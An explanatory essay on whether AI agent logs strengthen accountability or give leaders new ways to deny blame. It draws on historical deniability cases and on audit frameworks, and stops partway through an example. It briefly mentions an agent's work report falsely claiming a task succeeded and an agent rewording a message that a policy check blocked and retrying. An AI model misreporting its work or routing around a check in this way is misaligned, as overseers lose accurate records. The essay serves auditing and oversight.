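# Do AI agents' logs strengthen accountability or create new ways to deny responsibility?

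## What does it take to hold someone responsible for what an AI agent did?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks people give it by using software tools, for example to send email or change files. The software that runs the agent usually stores a record of its instructions and actions. Leaders of firms and governments have often escaped blame because they gave orders orally or the written record disappeared. An agent's record could make this harder, but leaders could also avoid blame in a new way, by saying that the machine did it.

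A made-up case, extended from an example in *Auditable Agents* by Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), helps to distinguish the parties. A sales executive at an engineering firm tells her team to have the firm's agent clear a backlog of enquiries by Friday. The agent drafts a reply to an outside buyer and attaches a confidential price document. An employee clicks "confirm" on a prompt, and the email goes out. When the leak comes to light, the executive blames the employee, who approved the message. The employee says he had dozens of prompts to get through and trusted the product. Lawyers for the firm, which is the deployer (the organisation using the agent), blame the vendor (the agent's supplier) for letting a confidential file through. The vendor's lawyers reply that the executive's own department chose which folders the agent could open.

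Nian and colleagues ask three questions about an incident like this: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They write that most agent systems now in use do not let anyone answer these questions with confidence.

### The agent, the harness and the log

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is the software that runs the agent, passes on its tool calls and usually writes its log. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the basic loop, in which the agent receives a prompt, calls the model, carries out an action, observes the result and starts again. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness also determines what information the model receives, which tools it may call and when it has to stop.

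Researchers have not settled on one definition, but the division of labour between model and harness is clear enough in the email case. The model only wrote a request to use the email tool, specifying a recipient and an attachment. The harness held that request, showed the employee a prompt, sent the message after he clicked, and passed the server's reply to the model. Some popular harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, come from the companies that make the models, so the record of what an agent did may come from its vendor's own software.

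The agent log is the stored record of the agent's instructions, tool calls, results and approvals. An entry for the email might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the email |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 10:42:07 |
| Agent version | Release numbers of the agent and of the model inside it |
| User | The employee's account |
| Tool | Send email |
| Arguments | The buyer's address, the text of the message, the name of the attached file |
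| Approval | "Confirm" clicked from the employee's account at 10:42:05 |
| Result | Mail server accepted the message |

Real systems vary in what they record. Nian and colleagues describe a program that checks each tool call before it runs. The program saves the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision to allow or block the call. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that when one agent hands a task to another, the log entry should name the agent that asked and the permission it used. In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) proposed a common log format to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The proposal is still one author's draft, but Cowper (2026), who lists the fields an earlier version required, calls it the closest thing to an emerging standard.

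*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and recommends logging reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected. It says developers should build the logging, and deployers should configure it and protect it from tampering. That division is sensible engineering, but when a log lacks needed detail, the developer and deployer can blame each other for that too.

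When the agent finishes, it also writes a work report summarizing what it did. The report is easy to confuse with the log because both are text describing the same actions, but the harness writes the log as the calls go through, while the model writes the report and can get it wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked" when the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recommends using ordinary code to check an agent's claims against the actual state of the system. In the email case, a work report reading "replied to the buyer with the standard brochure" would be much weaker evidence than the file name in the log, and the copy in the buyer's inbox would be better evidence than either.

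### What accountability requires

Whether a complete and accurate log makes anyone accountable depends on what accountability means. The most useful definition here comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. For the leaked document, it might be the firm's board, a data protection regulator or a judge.

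The definition consists of information, questioning, judgement and consequences, and a log supplies only information. Even that information is incomplete, because after a failure Bovens expects the actor to explain and justify its conduct as well as supply data. The entry above gives the file name and the time of the click, but not the executive's reasons for the Friday deadline or anyone's reasons for letting a sales agent open the pricing folder. A regulator who wants those reasons has to question a person and needs the power to make that person answer.

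Bovens does not count transparency as accountability, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular forum will scrutinise it. A firm with perfect logs that no outsider can demand to see is even further from accountability. Bovens also requires that consequences be possible, though they need not follow in every case and can be as informal as bad publicity. Some scholars think that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens answers that without possible consequences the actor is merely volunteering information.

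Engineers tend to use "accountability" more narrowly than Bovens does. For Nian and colleagues, it means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without records good enough to support this, and they have a strong case that missing records make an audit much harder. But even when an auditor correctly names the responsible person, that person may still not have to answer to anyone. Readers who think the engineering papers promise accountability in Bovens's sense will expect too much from logs.

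### Cause, blame and liability

"Who was responsible?" can also mean several things. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) separates these meanings with the example of a scientist carrying a tube of toxic material. If a fly gets in her eye and she stumbles and drops the tube, she causes her colleagues' deaths, but few people would blame her. If she drops it on purpose, she both causes their deaths and is to blame for them.

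The model's choice of attachment, the click, the deadline and the folder permissions all helped cause the email to go out, but causing harm is not enough for blame. The chapter's conditions for blame are that the person played a part in causing the harm, was able to weigh the options and decide, and had the relevant knowledge. Ignorance is not always an excuse, though. A driver who runs a red light without knowing the rule is still to blame, because drivers have a duty to know it. The chapter argues that blaming the agent makes no sense at present, because blame and punishment presuppose someone they can affect.

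A person can be legally liable without being to blame. Kiener explains in *AI and Responsibility* that under strict liability, the law can make a person pay compensation, or even convict them, whatever they knew or intended. A court might therefore order the firm to compensate a client for the leak even if everyone at the firm had taken reasonable care. Someone can also behave badly without being legally liable. The log may help with all of these questions, but it is most directly useful for the causal one.

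### Too many people, or nobody at all

Blame was hard to assign in large organisations long before they used AI agents. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. His *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) returned to the problem, using the example of the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001. The commission's final report gave 567 pages of detailed narrative but passed judgement on no individual. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. Thompson thinks investigators give up on holding individuals responsible too early, and he suggests describing the failure more narrowly. Nobody may be responsible for "the leak" as a whole, but somebody probably was responsible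 for leaving the pricing folder open to the agent. He also argues that an executive can be at fault without having foreseen a particular subordinate's mistake, because some kinds of fault are common enough that any competent official should expect them. Finally, he recommends that organisations name overseers in advance, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the structure fails again.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we hold people responsible only for what they can control, and that the makers and operators of machines that learn no longer control what those machines do. In one of his examples, an office elevator that adjusts itself to traffic in the building leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can fairly say that the elevator had changed its own settings since installation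 and that no one could have predicted this. Matthias concludes that we cannot justly blame anyone in such cases. Most of today's agents do not retrain themselves while they work, as the elevator does, but their behavior is also hard to predict. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, notes that New York City's chatbot for small businesses told owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips, although nobody at City Hall had programmed it to say so.

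The main reply to Matthias is that people chose to deploy the system. The 2025 chapter compares them to a driver with epilepsy who knows he might have a seizure, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist when he has one. He has no control of the car at the moment of the crash, but most of us would still hold him responsible because he knowingly took the risk. The chapter concedes that there may still be a gap where nobody could have foreseen the harm. The leaked document is far from such a case, because anyone who gives an agent a mailbox and a folder of confidential files can foresee that it may one day send the wrong file.

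Kiener goes further and argues that many people are responsible in cases where Matthias finds no one. He holds that anyone who helped cause a harm they had a duty to guard against owes the victims an explanation, even if they did nothing wrong and even if others contributed. He grants that dealing with so many answerable people is hard in practice. His account fits the email case rather well, since all four parties owe an answer and are trying to pass the question to someone else.

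Logs can help under only one of these diagnoses. With many hands, the responsible people exist, and records can help establish who did what. If Matthias is right about a case, nobody is responsible, so even a better log could not identify a responsible person.

### Two rival hypotheses

Plausible deniability is an arrangement that lets a leader credibly deny having known of or ordered an act. It undermines the conditions for blame, since a leader who gave no order seems not to have caused the act, and one whom nobody informed seems not to have known about it.

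One hypothesis is that agents make such arrangements much harder to keep up. Someone has to put an agent's task into words, and the harness can store those words along with every tool call, before anyone knows that there will be trouble. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that also record each human approval, override and correction, so that an organisation can reconstruct a decision and assign responsibility for it. The checking program that Nian and colleagues describe produces signed records that reveal later tampering. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call, while a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. If this hypothesis is right, investigators can check claims such as "I never ordered that" and "nobody told me" against the records.

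The rival hypothesis is that leaders will stop needing those excuses because agents will give them better ones. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which warned that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. The same fact makes a computer convenient to blame, because it doesn't suffer and won't name its superiors out of resentment, as an employee might. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) calls the excuse that the agent did it "responsibility laundering" and fears that granting AI systems legal personhood would make that excuse official.

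The employee who clicked "confirm" could become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. The deployer can argue that there was too much to oversee. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that regulators want responsibility to rest with deployers, while practitioners say that deployers struggle to monitor every agent and every decision. Farrar quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who expects a single task to pass through thousands of subagents, leaving a chain of decisions that no human can easily reconstruct.

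A leader can use any of these newer excuses without disputing the log. The executive in the email case can accept every entry, because she told the agent to answer enquiries without mentioning price documents, and the approval is in someone else's name. The decision to let the agent open the pricing folder may have been made months earlier, in a meeting that no harness recorded.

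## How did leaders avoid blame before machines kept records?

In 1975 Senator Frank Church led a US Senate committee that investigated whether the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had tried to kill foreign leaders, and whether any president had told it to. According to the Church Committee's report, *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975), CIA officers sent poison to the Congo to kill Patrice Lumumba, the country's first prime minister. They also plotted to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba from 1960 to 1965, for part of that time with American gangsters. Neither plot killed its target. After hearing more than 75 witnesses, whose sworn testimony filled over 8,000 pages, the committee found no order from any president but could not rule one out.

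Five old techniques help explain why such a large investigation failed to answer such a simple question. Leaders gave orders orally or indirectly, put a committee between themselves and the act, stayed uninformed, destroyed records, and let subordinates take the blame.

### From hiding the country to hiding the president

"Plausible denial" began as a way for officials in Washington to deceive foreign governments, with no need to deceive one another. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) traces it to a 1948 directive of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign policy and defence. The directive required the CIA to plan covert operations so that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if anyone uncovered them.

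By the early 1960s, officials had stretched the doctrine to mask the decisions of the president and his senior staff, the committee found in its chapter on the subject, *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation*. Subordinates had also stopped fully informing their superiors, so that the superiors could deny knowledge. Denial could then protect not only the country from Moscow but also politicians from Congress, whose job is to question them. In *Findings and Conclusions*, the committee called this extension of the doctrine "absurd" and "the antithesis of accountability".

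Cormac and Aldrich doubt that plausible denial fooled even foreigners. American newspapers discussed the CIA's training camps for Cuban exiles before the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and some of the CIA's supposedly secret armies had as many as 40,000 men. They are surely right about operations of that size, but a president's part in a decision is easier to hide than a country's part in an invasion. Everyone soon knew that the United States was behind the Bay of Pigs, yet fourteen years later the committee still could not establish who had authorised the murder plots of the same period.

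### Oral and indirect orders

Richard Bissell ran the CIA's covert operations until February 1962. He testified that he and a colleague had told the agency's director, Allen Dulles, about the gangster plot "circumlocutiously", and that Dulles had certainly understood. Bissell believed that Dulles had then told Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy in the same roundabout way, so that they could stop the operation if they wanted to but still deny knowing about it later. When a senator asked whether he was guessing, Bissell said he was.

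The committee thought this made no sense, because the president would have to know enough to approve the plot but little enough to deny it. Euphemisms also work only if both sides understand them the same way, and people at the CIA did not. For years officials talked of "getting rid of" Castro. John McCone, who succeeded Dulles, took phrases like this to mean overthrowing the Cuban government. Richard Helms, who succeeded Bissell, took them as authority to kill. Helms's own assistant testified that it had never occurred to him to read them that way. A CIA inspector general had already noted in 1967 that people who spoke of "disposing of Castro" might mean only removing his regime, while people who spoke vaguely of "doing something about Castro" might mean killing him.

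Senator Charles Mathias reminded Helms that Henry II of England had asked who would rid him of Archbishop Thomas Becket. Some of the king's knights then murdered Becket. Helms agreed that a CIA director might take such a remark from a president as authorisation.

Hints do leave traces, and the Church Committee's strongest evidence against any president came from the Lumumba case. In August 1960 an adviser told a group of senior officials that Eisenhower had "extremely strong feelings" about the need for "very straightforward action" in the Congo. The next day Dulles cabled the CIA's officer there that "in high quarters" Lumumba's removal was "an urgent and prime objective". One official who attended an NSC meeting that month testified that he understood Eisenhower to order the killing. Others who attended did not remember any such order, and the minutes were unclear. The committee concluded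 that one could reasonably infer that Eisenhower had authorised the plot, but it declined to find that he had.

Indirect orders protected presidents fairly well, but they gave subordinates too much freedom. In 1970 President Nixon told the CIA to stop Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile and set few limits on how. Middle-ranking CIA officers sent machine guns to Chilean plotters without consulting even the officer in charge of the programme. A different group of plotters then shot the head of the Chilean army, General René Schneider, while trying to kidnap him. The committee found no evidence that anyone in Washington had planned his death, but thought the freedom Nixon gave the CIA might have contributed to it. A leader who gives vague instructions to people or to an AI agent can't be sure what they will do.

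### A committee between the leader and the act

From 1955 the Special Group, a subcommittee of the NSC, was responsible for authorising covert operations. Its members were four senior officials, and its chairman usually decided which projects the president needed to consider. In 1962 a larger version, which included Attorney General Robert Kennedy, took charge of Operation Mongoose, a campaign of spying and sabotage against Castro's government. Helms described the group as a "circuit breaker" that existed "so that these things did not explode in the President's face".

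A correction to some minutes illustrates this. In March 1962 the group discussed Mongoose with President Kennedy, and the first version of the minutes recorded that it had received "tacit authorization" to go ahead. Six days later, after hearing this version read, the members unanimously agreed that "higher authority", their usual term for the president, had given no authorization of any kind. They asked for the minutes to be amended to say that the group itself had decided. In a draft of the Mongoose guidelines, "the President" had similarly been changed to "higher authority".

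Perhaps the minute-taker had misunderstood the meeting, but the correction attributed the decision to a group instead of one man, so no single person had to answer for it. Thompson's problem of many hands usually arises because organisations are complicated, but here officials may have created it on purpose. They failed to remove the evidence, though, because someone added the officials' objection as a note at the foot of the original minutes, and both versions survived.

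The group's more serious weakness was that it could control only what its members knew about. It demanded Mongoose proposals in what one witness called "nauseating detail", yet the CIA's officers never told it about the plots to kill Castro. William Harvey, who took over the gangster plot in 1961 and 1962, said that nobody would raise such a sensitive matter in so large a gathering, and Helms said much the same. Officials had built a group that could take responsibility for unpleasant decisions, but they thought the most unpleasant ones too embarrassing to bring to it. A president could also bypass the group, as Nixon did when he told the CIA not to consult it about Chile.

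### Keeping the leader uninformed

Helms told the senators that he and his colleagues felt they had been "hired out to keep those things out of the Oval Office". They also kept such things from the CIA's own director. McCone took over in November 1961, but Helms told him nothing about the gangster plot until August 1963, and then implied that it had ended before McCone arrived.

The officers gave inconsistent reasons for this silence. Some said that assassination was too sensitive to discuss with superiors, others that the plot was not important enough. Harvey said that April 1962 was too early to tell McCone, because the plot had not advanced far enough, and that August was too late, because he had already decided to end it. Bissell thought that informing the president was up to Dulles, and Harvey thought that informing McCone was up to Helms. Helms and Harvey also argued that Dulles had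 already approved the project, so they did not need to ask his successor. The committee called this "floating authorization" and sensibly rejected it, because a new director might disagree with the old one.

Leaders can also stay uninformed by not asking. In May 1961 Robert Kennedy and J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, received documents showing that the CIA was using the gangster Sam Giancana in secret efforts against Castro. The documents referred to "dirty business", but the committee found no evidence that either man asked what it was. It called their failure to ask a dereliction of duty.

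John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, gave a clear account of this technique when he testified to Congress about the Iran-Contra affair in July 1987. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran while trying to free American hostages in Lebanon. National Security Council staff then passed some of the proceeds to the Contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, although Congress had forbidden military aid to them. Poindexter took responsibility for approving this diversion and said he had deliberately kept it from Reagan to give him "some deniability so that he would be protected".

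Poindexter also testified that he was sure Reagan would have approved if asked. If that was true, Reagan had influenced the decision without knowing about it, because Poindexter had sat through many meetings with him and knew what he wanted. Asking him would have changed little, except that Reagan could not later have denied knowing about the decision.

This protection lasts only as long as the subordinate is willing to provide it, and Poindexter's position changed when he faced five criminal charges. *United States v. John M. Poindexter*, a chapter of the independent counsel Lawrence Walsh's report on the affair, says his lawyers tried to persuade the jury that Reagan had approved his actions, including those behind the charges. They called Reagan as a witness, and in seven hours of videotaped testimony he said that the affair was "a covert action that was taken at my behest", but he remembered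 few details and denied authorising any false statements to Congress.

### Hidden orders and missing ones

A leader's files may look the same whether the leader was told in private or never told at all. The Church Committee admitted that, even after a long investigation, it could not tell whether the evidence was inconclusive because plausible denial had hidden a president's order or because the CIA had acted without one.

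The senators asked Robert McNamara, who had been Kennedy's secretary of defence, whether the CIA had been a "rogue elephant" that nobody controlled, whether a secret channel had bypassed the official chain of command, or whether CIA officers had misunderstood their instructions. McNamara accepted none of these explanations. He said that the CIA was a highly disciplined organisation under the control of senior officials, but that he had never heard of the plots and could not reconcile these two facts.

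The committee therefore concluded that the presidents should have known about the plots, whether or not they did. In *Findings and Conclusions*, it held that presidents have a duty to find out about their government's major activities and to prevent the ones they do not want. The congressional committees that investigated Iran-Contra took a similar view twelve years later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Final Iran-Contra Report Refuses to Exonerate Reagan*, their majority held that Reagan should have known about the diversion of $3.8 million to the Contras, but left open whether he did.

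This standard is a good answer to leaders who arrange their own ignorance, because ignorance no longer excuses them. But it had little effect on these presidents. Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson were dead by 1975, and Reagan served out his term. The main consequence of the Church report was a rule for the future. In February 1976, President Ford signed an order that forbade government employees to take part in political assassination (National Security Archive, 2025).

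### Destroying the record

On 10 August 1962 the officials who oversaw Mongoose held a large policy meeting. According to Harvey, McNamara asked whether they should consider killing Castro, and the group wanted the suggestion off the record as fast as possible. The minutes do not mention it. The man who wrote them testified that he left out proposals the group quickly rejected, which may explain the omission. Three days later General Edward Lansdale, who ran Mongoose, sent out a memorandum assigning Harvey to plan for several things, "including liquidation of leaders". Harvey cut those words from his copy, then complained to Lansdale's office about the "stupidity of putting this type of comment in writing", and described both the cut and the complaint in a memorandum to Helms. That memorandum survived, and the committee found in it the exact words Harvey had removed.

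Helms went further in 1967, when he ordered that the working papers behind the inspector general's study of the plots be destroyed. But he had also commissioned the study, and he kept the finished report, which later gave the committee many of its leads.

Officials can also add misleading records to a file. Trenta's *'The Scarlet A' of Assassination* describes a plan to kill Castro's brother Raúl in a staged plane accident. CIA headquarters sent a cable calling off the attempt, but only after the plane had left, when the cable could affect nothing but the file. Bissell agreed that some cables of this kind served to protect their senders. False or self-serving records may be harder to deal with than missing ones, since an investigator who finds a gap at least knows to keep looking.

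Iran-Contra is the best example of a machine preserving records that officials tried to destroy. In November 1986, as the arms sales became public, Poindexter destroyed the only signed copy of a document in which Reagan had retroactively authorised the CIA's part in a 1985 missile shipment. His subordinate Oliver North shredded and altered many other papers. Both men then deleted messages from the office email system, where they had used a private channel to keep their messages from the rest of the staff. According to *United States v. John M. Poindexter*, North deleted 736 messages and Poindexter 5,012 between 22 and 29 November.

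Poindexter and North had overlooked the backup tapes. The White House routinely kept two weeks of tapes in case someone lost data by accident, and when the scandal broke, the agency that ran the system kept the tapes from 15 November onwards. Investigators recovered all the messages that had been in the two men's files in mid-November. One was a note saying "Well done", which Poindexter had sent in August after North lied to the House Intelligence Committee about his work for the Contras. Today's disappearing messages are designed not to leave such copies.

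The recovered messages helped to convict Poindexter of five felonies in April 1990, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison. An appeals court overturned the convictions the following year. Congress had promised Poindexter that nobody would use his testimony against him, and the court held that the prosecution had not done enough to keep it out of the trial. The messages were excellent evidence of what two subordinates had done, but they did little to settle what Reagan had known. North testified that he had sent Poindexter five or six memoranda about the diversion, but investigators found only drafts from April 1986. Poindexter, the one person who could have said that he told Reagan, denied telling him.

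Richard Nixon, by contrast, recorded himself. In February 1971 he had the Secret Service install hidden microphones in the Oval Office. They switched on at the sound of voices, so they captured conversations before anyone knew which would matter. In June 1972 men working for his re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. A White House aide told the Senate about the tapes in July 1973, and Nixon spent the next year refusing to hand over the important ones. The Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously in July 1974. On one of the tapes, made six days after the burglary, he approved a plan to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation. He resigned within days of the tape's release.

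Another tape, from three days after the burglary, has a gap of eighteen and a half minutes in a conversation between Nixon and his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. Haldeman's notes show that they discussed Watergate. Nixon's secretary, Rose Mary Woods, said that she might have erased about five minutes by mistake. A panel of technical experts found at least five separate erasures, but nobody ever proved who made them or recovered the missing words. The gap damaged Nixon badly in public, because people assumed the worst, but it probably also kept some evidence from the prosecutors. The rest of the tapes brought him down. He had controlled them for a year after their existence became known and could have burned them, as some of his advisers wished he had.

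### Scapegoats

In *The Prince*, written around 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli tells how Cesare Borgia brought order to the Romagna, a lawless region of Italy he had conquered. Borgia gave full powers to Remirro de Orco, a cruel and energetic man, who soon pacified the region and made himself hated. Borgia then wanted people to blame the cruelty on his minister's harsh nature and not on him, so he had Remirro killed. One morning the people of Cesena found the body in the town square, cut in two, with a block of wood and a bloody knife beside it. Machiavelli reports that the sight left them both satisfied and stunned.

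Remirro had done what people hated him for, which made him a convincing scapegoat. Borgia deceived them by leaving out that he had chosen Remirro and given him his powers. He also made sure that Remirro could not tell his side of the story, which later leaders have found harder to do.

The prosecutions after the My Lai massacre partly followed the same pattern. On 16 March 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed civilians in the Vietnamese village of My Lai. The US Army estimated that 347 people died, and the Vietnamese count is 504. The army charged 26 men over the killings or the cover-up, and convicted one of them, Lieutenant William Calley. A court-martial found him guilty of murdering 22 people and sentenced him to life in prison. After reductions in his sentence he served about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest.

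Calley said he had followed the orders of his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina. Medina had briefed the men orally the evening before, and they disagreed about whether he had told them to kill women and children. Medina denied that he had, and a second court-martial acquitted him. The most senior officer on trial, Colonel Oran Henderson, was also acquitted, and the army dropped its charges against the division's commander, Major General Samuel Koster. Polls showed that most Americans disapproved of Calley's conviction, and many called him a scapegoat. Calley was guilty of murder, so the word fits only in the sense that the blame stopped with him, partly because there was no written order.

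Leaders who blame a scapegoat risk that he will talk. John Dean, the White House lawyer who had helped run the Watergate cover-up, began to suspect in 1973 that Nixon's circle meant to blame him. He went to the prosecutors and then testified against the president on television. At first it was Dean's word against Nixon's, but a year later Nixon's White House tapes showed that Dean was right about the essentials.

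Institutions can also serve as scapegoats. If the CIA was a rogue elephant, no president had to answer for what it did. McNamara partly rejected this excuse, telling the senators that he and his colleagues could not escape responsibility for what the CIA had done, except for the assassination plots he said he had never heard of.

### The law's answer: command responsibility

Leaders may deny responsibility for war crimes by saying that they gave no order and knew nothing. Under the law of war's doctrine of command responsibility, a court can convict a superior of subordinates' crimes if the superior failed in a duty to prevent or punish them.

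The best-known early case is General Tomoyuki Yamashita's. He commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines from October 1944, and troops under his command killed tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. After the war an American military commission tried him for failing to control his men. The charge did not accuse him of ordering the killings, or even of knowing about them. His lawyers argued that American attacks had cut his communications, and that the troops in Manila were mostly naval forces who had stayed in the city after he decided to withdraw. The commission sentenced him to death, the US Supreme Court voted six to two not to intervene, and he was hanged on 23 February 1946.

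Justice Frank Murphy, one of the two dissenters, objected that American forces had done everything they could to wreck Yamashita's command and were now condemning him for the resulting disorder. Lawyers still disagree about what the case established. Some read the commission as concluding that crimes on such a scale could not have escaped his notice, while others think it held him liable merely because of his position, without proof that he personally did anything wrong.

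American courts did not apply the harsher reading to American officers. At Medina's trial in 1971, the judge told the panel that it could hold him responsible for his men's crimes only if he had actually known about them. Telford Taylor, a former chief prosecutor at Nuremberg, argued around the same time that senior American generals in Vietnam could also have been convicted under the standard used against Yamashita.

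Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, was meant to set a clearer test. A military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if the crimes resulted from his failure to control those forces properly, he knew or "should have known" about the crimes, and he did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent them, stop them or report them for prosecution. The test is easier on civilian superiors, such as most ministers, because a prosecutor has to show that they knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes.

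Because of this difference, keeping leaders uninformed protects civilians better than generals. A general who arranges not to hear bad news still risks liability, since a court can ask what a competent commander would have found out. A civilian leader whose staff keep every warning from him has no information to disregard. Had Article 28 applied to Poindexter's arrangement with Reagan, Poindexter's silence would have helped protect Reagan.

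Critics object even to the military version. "Should have known" is a test of negligence, but some of the crimes it covers, such as genocide, require a very specific intention. A commander could be convicted of the worst crimes in law because he read his reports carelessly. Defenders reply that his offence is his own failure to do a duty that came with his power over armed men. They can also point out that the limit to measures "within his power" answers much of Justice Murphy's complaint. Still, it seems wrong for a conviction to describe a careless commander in the same terms as one who wanted the killings.

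In practice the court has struggled to secure convictions. In 2016 its judges convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. Two years later the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little a commander in another country could do. To settle arguments like these, a court needs to know what information reached the leader, when, and what he could have done about it, and it can't learn that from a file that records only the act.

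Each of the five techniques supports a different excuse:

1. Oral or indirect orders: "I never told anyone to do that."
2. A committee in between: "The group decided, not me."
3. An uninformed leader: "Nobody told me."
4. Destroyed records: "There is nothing to show that I did."
5. A scapegoat: "The person who did it has already paid for it."

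## What does an agent's log show that an oral order did not?

Captain Medina briefed his men orally before My Lai, so investigators had no text to check when the men disagreed about what he had ordered. Someone who gives a task to an AI agent has to supply text, or at least a recording, because a language model can only process data.

Logs also make hints somewhat less useful for denying responsibility. Helms and McCone drew different conclusions from talk of "getting rid of" Castro, and the Church Committee had to rely on people's memories of what they had meant. If someone typed that phrase to an agent, an investigator could read it beside the agent's next tool call and see how the model interpreted it. If the vendor still offered that version of the model, the investigator could also give it the same words a hundred times to see how it usually interprets them.

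The harness can store the agent's actions as easily as its instructions, without anyone deciding to record them. Nixon's microphones and the White House backup tapes did so much damage because they also recorded automatically. Poindexter and North deleted thousands of messages but overlooked one set of tapes. An agent's email passes through several machines, so someone hiding it would have to remove it from the harness, the company's mail system and the recipient's inbox.

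The biggest change may be that investigators can learn from a missing record. The Church Committee could not tell whether a president had given an order secretly or had never given it. If a server has to issue a permission before an agent may act, and logs every permission it issues, a missing entry is good evidence that no permission was given. This works only if the log is complete and contains the right details.

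### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict that an auditor should be able to give. The verdict has five parts, each of which the auditor has to establish, and they match each part with a condition that the record must meet.

| Part of the verdict | Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, the action | Action recoverability | The log notes a database query but omits what the agent asked for and what it got back |
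| *c*, the context | Lifecycle coverage | The log omits a failed first attempt |
| *ν*, "comply" or "violate" | Policy checkability | The log has no field for something the rule depends on |
| *r*, who or what was responsible | Responsibility attribution | The log identifies the agent that made a call but not the one that asked for it |
| *σ*, the protection of the record | Evidence integrity | Someone can change an entry without leaving a trace |

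Context can change what a log entry means. Suppose a log shows that an agent sent an email with an employee's approval. That approval looks different if a policy check had blocked an earlier version and the agent had reworded the message and tried again. Nian and colleagues found that current tools rarely record retries, approvals and handovers as separate stages of a run.

A log can have an entry for every action and still lack most of the details an auditor needs. For example, if an agent sends 50 emails, an auditor may need the sender, recipient, attachment and approval for each one. A log that records only the sender of each email covers 100 percent of the actions but only 25 percent of the necessary details. Nian and colleagues therefore measure the two kinds of coverage separately.

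They also prove a small result about missing details. Under their definition, an auditor can decide whether the agent complied with a rule only if the surviving records of the relevant steps include every field the rule depends on. If one field is missing, the rule is undecidable: the available records fit both compliance and violation. For example, a firm might require an employee to approve each outside email before it is sent. If the log doesn't keep the time of approval, then however many entries it has, nobody can distinguish an approval given beforehand from one given an hour later.

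As stated, the result is slightly too strong, because a missing field matters only when the remaining fields don't settle whether the agent broke the rule. Suppose a rule requires approval for both the recipient and the file, and the log shows a recipient whom nobody had approved. The agent broke the rule whatever file it sent, so the auditor doesn't need the file name.

Leaving details out of a log is a quiet way to avoid blame. The people who design the log determine what anyone can learn from it later, and no one can recover a detail that left no trace anywhere. They may have good reasons for the omission, since privacy laws require firms to keep as little personal data as they can.

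The method also works only for rules that a machine can check, such as "No outside email without prior approval." A rule against disclosing anything that might identify a customer depends on the meaning of the text, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem.

It is hard to say how many agents meet the five conditions. Nian and colleagues ran their own scanner on six prominent open-source agent projects, and it reported 617 security problems, 44 percent of them critical. They argue that software with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This evidence is indirect, and the count may be too high. In their test of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, a later version of the scanner flagged 680 problems and then classified 615 as likely false alarms. They have not yet carried out a complete audit of any working agent.

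### Testing a firm's claim about its emails

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through a similar email case with invented records. A firm has an agent that can read one folder, summarise its contents and email documents. The firm says that "a person approves every external email", and an auditor wants to know whether that was true in March.

The statement is too vague to check, so Zhao rewrites it. The new claim is that every external email with an attachment that the agent sent in March complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. The policy requires a grant, a permission for a specified action that a server outside the agent's control issues and records. The grant must list the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent.

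The agent keeps its own log, the authorisation server logs grants, and the mail gateway, which every outside email must pass through, logs deliveries. One proven violation contradicts the claim that every relevant email complied. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records include every relevant email and that each one complied. Without a proven violation or that evidence, the auditor cannot decide whether the claim is true.

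In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step, but it also lets the agent email any address, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. Giving the agent more access than it needed already counts against the firm, but the configuration proves nothing about what the agent sent in March or about any employee.

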